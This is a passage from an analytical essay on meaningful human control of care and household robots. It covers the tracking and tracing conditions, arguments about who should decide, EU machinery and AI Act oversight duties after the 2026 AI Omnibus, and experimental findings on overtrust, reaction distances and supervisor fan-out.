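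Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to people who act through machines. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

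Suppose a hospital robot lifts patients out of bed and into a wheelchair. Each lift should take account of reasons such as a patient's pain, her refusal, an operation she had the day before and her wish to stay covered in front of visitors. A lift that goes well does not show that the robot tracks these reasons. The robot tracks them only if it would also have stopped if she had cried out, and would never have started if she had said no. A robot that judges pain by how hard a patient pushes against its arms might complete most lifts safely, but it would fail with a patient too weak to push, just as the wolf detector would fail with a husky in the snow.

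The hospital can help by changing how it uses the robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that separate lanes could keep a self-driving car under control even if it cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, a ward could reserve the robot for patients who can speak and have not had recent surgery. To satisfy the tracing condition, the ward might have a physiotherapist who knows what the robot cannot detect and accepts that she is accountable for the lifts she permits.

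Suppose instead that a nursing assistant stands by the bed with a working stop button. The robot begins to lift a man who had a hip replacement yesterday. Its software does not read surgical notes. The engineers know this but assume that the hospital will decide who is safe to lift. The assistant knows that he is in charge of the lift, but someone has told him that the robot "checks the records", so he sees no reason to press the button, and the lift dislocates the patient's hip.

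Neither condition is met here. The robot would have made the same lift whether or not the man had had an operation, so it was not tracking the reason that mattered most. The assistant accepts responsibility for the lift but misunderstands the robot's limits. The engineers understand those limits but do not regard the lift as their responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division between programmers who know what a weapon cannot do and commanders who overestimate it.

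Königs could reply that somebody was careless, perhaps whoever misinformed the assistant, and so there is no responsibility gap. That seems right, but it does not help the man with the dislocated hip. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, and can be blamed if it happens. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. A weakness of this idea is that a hospital director who did so would give the family someone to hold to account, but could not prevent the injury unless she also understood the robot.

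The fall-catching robot, by contrast, can be under meaningful human control even though nobody can intervene during the second in which it acts. It meets the first condition if it reliably tells a fall from a hug or a dance and holds people without breaking their ribs. It meets the second if someone who knows how often it gets this wrong decided to use it and is ready to answer for that decision.

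This makes preparation as important as supervision for people who work with robots. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots should check beforehand whether their aircraft's systems will allow them to do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this unduly difficult. A plain list of what the robot does not check would have helped the nursing assistant more than a second stop button.

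Meaningful human control does not guarantee good treatment, however. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war controls it and commits a crime by using it. A hospital could fully control a robot that lifts patients too roughly because managers want the beds freed quickly. The tracking condition covers only the "relevant" reasons, and people can disagree about whose reasons those are.

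### Whose decision is it?

Three further arguments concern who should have control. The first is that a human should make certain decisions about a person, such as whether to restrain a resident, stop her treatment or move her out of her home. These decisions depend on what each of these things would mean to her. Whoever decides should be able to understand that and listen to her objections, and robots can't do this in the way she is owed.

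The military version of this argument is that no machine, however advanced, should control whether a human lives or dies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute it to the Holy See, among others. In care, danger to life is a poor test of whether a person must make the decision. A robot that catches a falling man may save his life, and nobody thinks a person has to decide whether it should. The argument works better for decisions that leave time to deliberate and depend on a view of how someone should live.

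Even then, the human may decide in name only. Sparrow describes fighter pilots who choose targets from icons that a computer has already labelled as friends or enemies. A doctor who approves a restraint because a robot has classified the resident as aggressive is in a similar position.

Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. People who have to make such choices can suffer for it, and Danaher's 2022 paper argues that it is sometimes better to delegate them to a machine and accept the resulting responsibility gap. That would spare the doctor, but it would leave the patient who loses out, or her family, with nobody to argue with, and they arguably have the stronger claim. Of the five arguments for human control, only this one requires a person's approval before the robot acts, and only for a few serious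 decisions.

The fourth argument is that a society should decide, through its laws and institutions, what its robots may do. Robots in hospitals, schools and streets impose risks on people who did not choose them, and people should have a say in the risks that others impose on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this argument to self-driving cars, which should follow the traffic rules that public authorities have set rather than one driver's peculiar interpretation of them.

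This supports control over design and deployment, but it counts against giving every user complete control, since a user might switch off a limit that protects visitors. It also requires that society be able to refuse robots. Matthias thought that society had to either accept learning machines or do without them, and that doing without them was unrealistic. If he was right, society had little real choice. It is more realistic to decide about particular uses, such as robots that restrain people, and to keep the staff and skills a hospital would need to stop using a robot it came to regret.

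The last argument is that adults have a right to run their own lives, which includes deciding who or what may touch them, move them or enter their bedroom. This right is worth little if they cannot exercise it while a robot is touching or moving them. So users should be able to refuse a robot's help beforehand and stop it once it has begun.

Adults are generally free to refuse a nurse's help, even if they may hurt themselves by doing so. The same argument supports letting them stop a robot, even though they may hurt themselves by stopping it at the wrong moment. The argument is harder to apply to children and people with dementia, who may not be able to judge the risk.

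Self-determination supports a standing power to intervene, and it is the only one of the five arguments that supports giving this power to the user in particular. A carer with a remote control may satisfy the need to correct mistakes, but her control does not protect the right of the man being lifted to stop the robot himself. Having to operate a robot continuously, however, could leave a user with less control over his life. A man who cannot move his arms and has to approve every movement of a feeding robot will spend his dinner supervising it. He may prefer to talk to his wife while the robot feeds him, as long as it stops when he tells it to.

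## What does European law now require so that people can control a robot?

If a robot feeds a man who cannot use his arms, he can talk to his wife during the meal only if the builder has made the robot stop when he tells it to. In the EU, most of the builder's duties come from the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). In July 2026, the AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed what each of them covers.

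As of December 2026, robot makers do not yet have to follow the Machinery Regulation or the AI Act's duties for AI inside regulated products. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, and the AI Act's duties apply from 2 August 2028. Shops may keep selling machines that manufacturers put on the market under the old directive before January 2027.

### An emergency stop, with exceptions

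Annex III of the Machinery Regulation lists the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone may sell it. The requirement closest to the Parliament's "at all times" is that the emergency stop must be "available and operational at all times, regardless of the operating mode". People must be able to see the stop control, recognise it and reach it quickly. Once someone has pressed it, the machine must stay still until someone deliberately releases the control, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

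The emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. For example, a lifting robot could lower its patient back onto the bed, and a humanoid could kneel instead of collapsing. The robot must also not drop what it is holding, even if the power or the network fails. These rules are a clear improvement on the Parliament's 2017 charter, which worded its kill switch provision loosely.

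A machine needs no emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, or if it is a portable machine that people hold or guide by hand. The more important exception for mobile robots is that none of the rules on stopping apply to the "travelling function". The emergency stop on a humanoid robot in a kitchen must therefore cover its arm movements, while separate rules cover its walking.

Under those rules, an autonomous mobile machine must either stay inside an enclosed zone with protection around the edge or detect people, pets and obstacles near it, and some machines must do both. A family can't fence off its kitchen, so the robot's sensors are the main protection there. A machine under remote control, as NEO often is, must also stop automatically if the operator loses control, if it detects a safety fault or if the signal confirming the connection fails to arrive in time.

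The requirements in Annex III are mandatory, but where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer has to come as close to it as possible. Without this qualification, nobody could sell a new kind of machine until every safety problem had a solution. But it also means that "at all times" can be a weaker requirement for a humanoid than for a circular saw, because engineers know much better how to stop a saw safely.

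### Robots that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation has further requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can work at different levels of autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be able to record data about its safety decisions, which must remain available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine "at all times" so that it stays safe.

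Defining the task is easy for a robot that carries tablets to hospital beds, but much harder for a general-purpose humanoid, whose main attraction is that its owner can ask it to do almost anything. A manufacturer might define the humanoid's task as "household chores", which would exclude very little. Limits on where the robot can go are more useful, since a manufacturer can keep it off the stairs or out of the bathroom.

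The requirement about correction is similar to the Parliament's demand but narrower. Its purpose is to keep the machine safe, and it doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction. A manufacturer could arguably comply by sending out software updates. The requirement doesn't help a man with early dementia who wants his companion robot to be quiet at three in the morning, because a talkative robot is not unsafe.

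A related rule requires manufacturers to prevent a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while it is learning, where the change could create a hazard. Matthias's robot dog would not comply with this rule, because it can learn to gallop around toddlers. The manufacturer could not excuse itself by saying that it never programmed the galloping, because its duty was to limit what the dog could learn.

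The recorded data are of little direct use to a victim, because they serve only to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation. The same restriction covers a second log, which lists interventions in the machine and versions of its safety software and must go back five years. If a robot drops a woman, her family cannot use the Machinery Regulation to find out why, although they may have other means if they claim compensation.

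### Knowing what the robot is about to do

European law requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt self-evolving machines to respond appropriately to people, through words, gestures, facial expressions or movement. The machines must also communicate their planned actions, and the reasons for them, in a way operators can understand. A patient, for example, can refuse to be lifted by a robot only if she knows that it is about to lift her.

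Under the Machinery Regulation, an operator is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. A nurse who starts a lifting robot is therefore an operator, while the patient it lifts is an "exposed person" unless she is also working the controls. The robot must respond appropriately to the patient, but it only has to explain its planned actions to the nurse. It could easily explain them to the patient too, who has more reason than the nurse to want to know what it is about to do.

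The same part of Annex III requires manufacturers to allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, and to avoid monitoring that demands long periods of concentration. If a frail man operates his own robot, a stop button he is too weak to press would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

Manufacturers must also take account of the psychological stress that a machine may cause people who share a space with it or interact with it directly. This requirement appears among the rules on moving parts, so it most naturally covers fear of being hit or startled. It applies rather poorly to dependence on a companion robot or grief at losing one, even though the Parliament was worried about people becoming emotionally attached to robots.

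Autonomous mobile machines must also have a "supervisory function", again where relevant. It sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts them to danger. The supervisor may use it only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see, directly or indirectly, where the machine is moving and working. The supervisor need not watch constantly, but the machine must not be able to operate if the function is inactive.

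This makes sense in a warehouse. In a widow's flat, it could mean that a robot may not unload the dishwasher unless someone elsewhere can look into her kitchen. The words "where relevant" presumably allow a manufacturer to leave the function out, or to give it to the widow on a tablet. NEO's remote operators steer the robot, which a supervisor may not do. They seem closer to what the regulation calls a "driver", a term that includes someone who guides a machine by remote control.

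### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 is the AI Act's main provision on human control. It binds the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it. Suppose a rehabilitation clinic straps an exoskeleton, a powered frame, to the legs of a woman recovering from a stroke. The exoskeleton's AI judges when she is trying to take a step, and a physiotherapist oversees the system.

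The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must be in proportion to those risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the necessary measures into the exoskeleton, tell the clinic which measures to take, or both.

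So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the physiotherapist to do the following:

- Understand what the exoskeleton can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong. If the AI misreads patients who have a tremor, she needs to know this before she straps one in.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.
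- Interpret the output correctly. A green light might mean that the patient is stable, or only that the sensors are working.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a patient who is standing up, that probably means a frame that holds her weight.

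In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 requires a switch but not a gate, because the physiotherapist does not have to approve each step before the exoskeleton takes it. The duty to explain the system's limits may be the most valuable item on the list. It would have helped the nursing assistant who believed his lifting robot checked surgical records.

All these powers belong to the person the clinic puts in charge. Article 14 does not require the provider to give the patient her own button, even though she is the one in the frame. Article 14 therefore fits the argument for correcting mistakes much better than the argument that adults should decide what may move their bodies.

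Article 26 sets out the matching duties of the deployer, here the clinic. The clinic must use the exoskeleton according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell its staff before it introduces the system at work.

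"Authority" matters as much as training. A physiotherapist is not free to use the stop button if she has to ask a manager before taking a patient out of the exoskeleton.

Families have none of these duties. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a daughter who buys a robot for her father does not have to appoint a competent overseer or keep logs. This exemption is reasonable, but it means that control of a robot in a private home depends almost entirely on what the provider has built in.

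The AI Omnibus postponed both articles without changing their wording. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Even then, they will not cover every exoskeleton. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may help patients in public hospitals.

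### Why machinery left the main regime

Annex I of the AI Act divides related EU product laws into two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in products covered by Section A laws. For products covered by Section B laws, they take effect only once the EU has written corresponding requirements into the product law itself. The AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from the German occupational safety body KAN, this amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

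For a high-risk AI system that is part of a machine, little of the AI Act still applies directly beyond the rule that classifies it, provisions on testing and the final provisions. Articles 14 and 26 no longer apply to it. Instead, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation and apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The text of the AI Omnibus covers human oversight, although Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) did not include it among the examples in its summary of the key obligations, which included risk management and documentation.

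Industry had pressed for the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the trade association for digital companies, welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment". A conformity assessment is how a manufacturer shows that its product meets the law. The French body EUROGIP explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will no longer have to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. DIGITALEUROPE estimated that a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in the first year.

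The real saving is probably smaller. For products still in Section A, the AI Act requires manufacturers to follow the product law's own assessment procedure and check the AI requirements as part of it. Much of the expense presumably comes from meeting those requirements, and the delegated acts are supposed to reintroduce equivalent ones. DIGITALEUROPE also based its figure on a report by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute on standards under the AI Act as a whole.

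Trade unions opposed the move. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) gives the example of a forklift truck whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognise a person, and the driver has to brake. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The ETUC complains that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's obligations, and that workers must now wait until August 2028 for rules whose content nobody knows.

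The wait matters less than it seems to, because under the AI Omnibus the duties for AI in toys and medical devices also start in August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Machinery will fall behind them only if the Commission misses its deadline. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation will at least require learning machines to record their safety decisions, although it won't give the forklift driver access to the records.

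The ETUC's concern about what the transfer will leave out is better founded. The delegated acts do not have to reflect Article 26, and they can add only health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines, so they are poorly suited to setting duties for hospitals. A clinic that uses a high-risk medical exoskeleton will have to appoint a trained overseer with the authority to stop it, but a hospital that uses a lifting robot classed as machinery will have no such duty under either regulation, even if the robot's AI is just as risky. Workplace safety law requires employers to train staff who use equipment, but it is meant to protect the staff rather than the patient. National governments could fill the gap, because the Machinery Regulation lets them set rules to protect people while machines are in use.

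According to Social Europe's article, the Commission has launched a proposal, but no draft delegated act appears to be public as of early December 2026. Once the Commission adopts an act, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would need to adopt the act by about the end of March 2028.

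An earlier attempt to delay the rules failed, at least for AI. In September 2025, four European manufacturers' associations issued a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*. They wanted at least 24 more months before independent checks of learning safety systems became compulsory, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The ETUC replied that such checks were crucial for safety. In March 2026, the associations published a new version that asked only for a delay to the cybersecurity rules, and the AI Omnibus did not change the January 2027 start date.

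### Four robots and the test in Article 6

AI in a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it meets two conditions. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in the Act, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation, known as a notified body, checks it before sale.

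The AI Omnibus clarified both conditions. AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only convenience, performance or other purposes unrelated to safety. The ETUC's forklift brake therefore still counts as one. A third-party assessment that concerns only risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference, does not satisfy the second condition.

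The table applies these tests to four products. Several answers are uncertain and depend on what the manufacturer says the product is for.

| Product | Household appliance exclusion | Toy law | Medical device law | Third-party assessment for safety | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home humanoid, such as NEO | Disputable; would take it out of the Machinery Regulation | No | No, unless sold for a medical purpose or to compensate for a disability | Yes, if it is machinery and a self-evolving system keeps people safe; otherwise probably not | AI requirements through the delegated acts, or none by this route |
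| Talking companion with few moving parts, such as ElliQ | Probably excluded, as an appliance or as information technology equipment | No, if made for adults | No, unless sold for a medical purpose | Probably not | Not high-risk by this route, but possibly as emotion recognition |
| Toy robot | Rarely matters, because toy law takes priority for the risks it covers | Yes | No | Only where harmonised standards are missing or the maker has not fully applied them | Unclear; if high-risk, the AI Act applies directly |
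| Rehabilitation exoskeleton | No | No | Yes | Usually | High-risk; the AI Act applies directly |

The Machinery Regulation may not cover a humanoid that folds laundry and loads the dishwasher. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. The Commission's guide to the earlier Machinery Directive described household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and the humanoid's chores are also housekeeping.

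If the authorities accept that argument, neither the rules on emergency stops, correction and supervision nor the delegated acts will apply to the robot. Its AI would not be high-risk under Article 6(1) either, because radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess safety themselves. But the Machinery Regulation would cover the same robot in a care home, because that is not domestic use. An older woman living in her own home could therefore lack the legal guarantee of an emergency stop that she would have in a care home.

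It would be better to read the exclusion narrowly. Humanoids, unlike washing machines, can walk about and pick up knives, and the rules for washing machines do not deal with a machine that might fall on a child. A manufacturer that advertises help with getting out of bed would also struggle to call its robot a household appliance. But until the authorities settle the point, manufacturers have a reason to advertise their humanoids as housekeepers.

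Even if the humanoid counts as machinery, a notified body has to check it only if a self-evolving system that uses machine learning performs a safety function, such as recognising a child in the robot's path. IBF Solutions reports that manufacturers say it is still unclear what this category covers. If it covers only systems that continue to learn after sale, a company could train its software in the laboratory, stop it from learning further and then assess the robot without a notified body. The AI would not be high-risk, and the delegated acts would not cover it. Software that has stopped learning is more predictable, but it can still fail to recognise a child.

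The Commission can add to the list of machines that need independent checks. It has ordered a study of accident data for this purpose, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report from the construction equipment industry. Home humanoids have hardly any accident record because they have only just gone on sale. But if a machine has a serious inherent risk, the law lets the Commission treat uncertainty about how to assess a new technology as one reason to list it, so the Commission need not wait for a series of injuries.

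A talking companion such as ElliQ is unlikely to injure anyone physically, so a product law focused on physical hazards has little to regulate. But the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition, defined as inferring feelings from biometric data such as a face or voice. A companion that infers sadness from its owner's voice could therefore be high-risk from December 2027, while one that infers it only from the owner's words would not be, even though it might affect the owner just as much.

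For the toy robot, a lot depends on whether its AI is a safety component. A storytelling chatbot has no safety function, but a parent could argue that its failure endangers health if it tells a six-year-old where to find matches. It is also unclear whether the toy meets the assessment condition, because toy law lets manufacturers check their own products if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The AI Omnibus preserves such choices even for products that contain high-risk AI, so a toy might be high-risk without a notified body assessing it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation in May, include a part on AI in regulated products.

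The exoskeleton is the easiest case. Powered therapy devices normally belong to a class of medical device that must be assessed by a notified body, and an AI mistake could make the patient fall. Medical devices also stayed in Section A, so Article 14 will apply directly. Some machines that disabled people use every day will get less scrutiny. Electric wheelchairs are normally in the lowest class, which needs no notified body, so AI that steers a wheelchair around obstacles would fall outside Article 6(1), even though a mistake could send its user down a flight of stairs.

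### Standards for robots that can fall over

Annex III does not specify how hard someone should have to press a stop button or how fast a robot may approach a person. Manufacturers usually look for such details in standards, preferably harmonised ones, which the Commission has formally recognised.

The main standard for home robots is ISO 13482, from 2014. It covers three kinds of personal care robots: mobile servants, machines that physically assist people and machines that carry them. It excludes toys and medical devices, so it fits only the humanoid well among the four products in the table. ISO has been working on a revision that would cover service robots more generally.

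A robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright when its motors stop, but one on two legs may fall on whoever is beside it. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. The draft is for industrial robots, however, and a toddler, unlike a factory worker, cannot learn to keep clear of a machine that might topple. A company that sells a humanoid for the home may therefore have to work out for itself how the robot should stop "without creating additional risks".

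Standards for AI are late as well. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By then they had produced one harmonised standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems. The lack of standards weakens a safeguard in the AI Omnibus that lets machinery manufacturers rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own. The quality management standard does not explain how to design a stop control or warn a supervisor in time. The Commission's official guide to the new machinery requirements was also unfinished in April 2026, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026).

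In January 2025 the Commission adopted a request for new machinery standards that covers AI safety features. The request also asks the standards bodies to consider people with special needs where possible, according to minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2025), which advises the Commission. For a robot that helps disabled people, this could determine whether the user can operate the emergency stop. A user who cannot move their arms cannot press a button on the robot's back, even if it is "quickly accessible" to a nurse standing behind the robot.

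## Can a human supervisor keep control in practice?

An emergency stop works only if a person notices that something is wrong, decides to act and reaches the control in time. European law mostly addresses whether that person has the means and authority to stop the robot. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how well people perform this role, mainly in factories, cockpits and laboratories, with discouraging results.

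### Why attention and skill fade

The best-known explanation of why human supervisors struggle to keep control comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants. Engineers there automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both watching and taking over.

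Even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A nurse who watches a medicine robot that goes wrong once a month faces this problem for most of her shift. An alarm would help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the nurse keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

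Taking over is even harder. Physical skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost the skill to step in. Operators also need to know what the machine has been doing. In the plants Bainbridge describes, people who ran the process by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. When a robot stops halfway through lifting a frightened man, the carer who runs to help has a few seconds to understand the situation. If she has relied on the robot for three years, she may also have forgotten how to move him by hand.

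Like Matthias, Bainbridge doubts that a person can check a machine that works faster and with more information, and calls this "an impossible task". That seems too strong for many care robots, since a nurse who can't check how a robot combines its sensor readings can still see that it is heading for the stairs. But the phrase is fair when the nurse can't see the mistake, as when the robot brings a cup that looks right but contains the wrong dose.

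People also come to trust machines too much. Automation bias can make a supervisor miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or follow the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the finding that this bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness apparently does not eliminate it.

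Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator. She also argued that machines should fail obviously, because an automatic system can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one, they should not build a system whose failure would have unacceptable consequences.

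Training is the expensive part of keeping a human supervisor in control. The more reliable the machine, the less practice its supervisors get, so the most successful systems may need the most training. For a care home that bought a robot to save on staff, the cost of this training would offset some of the savings.

### Following a robot that has already failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots, which took place at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led volunteers, mostly students, to a meeting room, where they filled in a survey. They did not know that a hidden researcher was controlling the robot or that an emergency was coming. The robot led 13 of the 26 people in the main experiment efficiently. It led the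 other 13 by a roundabout route, going into the wrong room and circling twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*

The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

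Another 16 people met robots that failed more badly. One robot stopped on the way to the room, and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Another pointed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Most people still did not leave the way they had come in. *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (R&D World, 2016) reports Robinette's totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit.

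There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the volunteers rated the emergency as not very realistic and that few noticed the exit sign. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* points out that people may also obey a robot in a study because they are enthusiastic about taking part. The volunteers were also not supervisors, since nobody had asked them to check the robot and they had no means of stopping it.

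A later study, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), reports that about 95 per cent of 112 unsuspecting people followed a robot to a more distant, less familiar exit after researchers set off a smoke alarm. The first result was therefore probably not due to chance. Following the robot is not always a mistake, however, because evacuees tend to crowd towards the door they came in by, and a robot that leads some of them elsewhere could save lives.

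People can lose trust in robots quickly when the danger is less vivid. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way out of a virtual maze on a computer, with or without a robot guide. When the robot guided them badly, the share who said they trusted it fell by 53 per cent, and people who didn't trust it mostly chose not to use it again. The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that the physical robot became an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. If so, people may be least critical of a robot in an emergency, when a supervisor is most needed.

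### Newer studies of overtrust

People can overtrust a robot even when there is no emergency. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a household health robot telling someone to take their medicine at 4 pm, although the person remembered the time as 5 pm. When asked what they would do in that person's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time.

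Some participants saw a version in which the robot gave a detailed explanation and showed its records. This made no significant difference to their decisions, but the share who thought that someone else had altered the robot's information rose from about 5 to 35 per cent. Participants often followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference. Their average age was 41, and they had no real medicine to take. For someone who often forgets, following the robot may be sensible. Still, a supervisor who suspects a fault but follows the robot anyway provides little protection.

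In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid in 68 per cent of the trials in which it was wrong, not far below the 75 per cent for a set of trials in which following it helped. People's stated trust in the aid only moderately predicted whether they followed it, so a hospital cannot find out how well its nurses supervise a robot by asking how much they trust it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, however, reviews research in which older adults' trust in a robot fell significantly after it made a medication error, no matter how warm its manner. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people became less willing to give a robot more work after as few as two errors. People seem to respond to mistakes they can recognise and have time to think about. They do much worse when they are in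 a hurry, or when the robot might know something they don't.

Few of these experiments involve the people who would supervise a robot at home. The 54 participants in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of repeated robot failures, were aged 18 to 39 and mostly students or university staff. Wagner describes a more relevant survey, which asked parents of children with mobility disorders about exoskeletons. The children were nine years old on average, and 55 per cent of the parents expected their child to climb, jump or run in an exoskeleton.

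Suspicion does not always lead to action either. In another experiment that Wagner describes, a robot asked students to let it into a secure building. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had wondered whether it was carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in.

### How far a robot travels before someone stops it

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to react. Suppose a robot is moving through a flat at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, while someone in another city watches through its camera. A child steps into its path. The supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice and press stop, and the network adds 0.2 seconds. These figures are illustrative.

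Distance before braking = speed × (human delay + network delay) = 1 × (1.5 + 0.2) = 1.7 metres.

The robot then has to brake. If it slows by 1 metre per second every second, it travels another half metre before it stops, for a total of 2.2 metres, and many hallways are not much longer than that.

Removing the network delay entirely would save only 20 centimetres. The robot's speed and the supervisor's attention matter much more. The table shows how far the robot travels before braking when the supervisor is already watching closely and when she takes 5 seconds to react because she is looking at something else. Both columns include the network delay. The highest speed is the manufacturer's figure for the walking pace of NEO, the home humanoid, as Mchunu (2026) lists it in *1X NEO Review (2026)*.

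| Robot's speed | Supervisor watching closely (1.5 seconds) | Supervisor looking elsewhere (5 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres per second | 0.85 metres | 2.6 metres |
| 1 metre per second | 1.7 metres | 5.2 metres |
| 1.4 metres per second | 2.4 metres | 7.3 metres |

A remote person therefore cannot be the main protection against collisions at close range. The robot has to rely on its own sensors and move slowly enough for them to prevent a collision. Halving the speed halves the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake and cuts the braking distance to a quarter. A remote supervisor is much more useful for slower problems, such as a robot that keeps trying to open the wrong door.

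### How many robots one person can supervise

Remote supervision is cheap only if one person looks after several robots. Roboticists call the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out". They calculate it by dividing the time a robot can work alone by the time each intervention takes, then adding one.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that each robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help.

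Fan-out = 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 robots.

The supervisor helps one robot for two minutes, moves on to the next, and returns to the first after twelve minutes, just as it needs her again. The calculation assumes that she never rests and that the robots need help in turn. Real robots don't take turns, and if each of the six needs help at random times for a sixth of the time, there is about a 60 per cent chance that when one calls for help, at least one of the other five needs it too. A network failure or a faulty software update could affect all six at once.

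The supervisor also has to work out what is happening in each home before she can help. If this adds a minute to each intervention, the fan-out falls to 10 ÷ 3 + 1, or about four robots. In cluttered flats where a robot can manage only four minutes alone, the fan-out is three, even with two-minute interventions.

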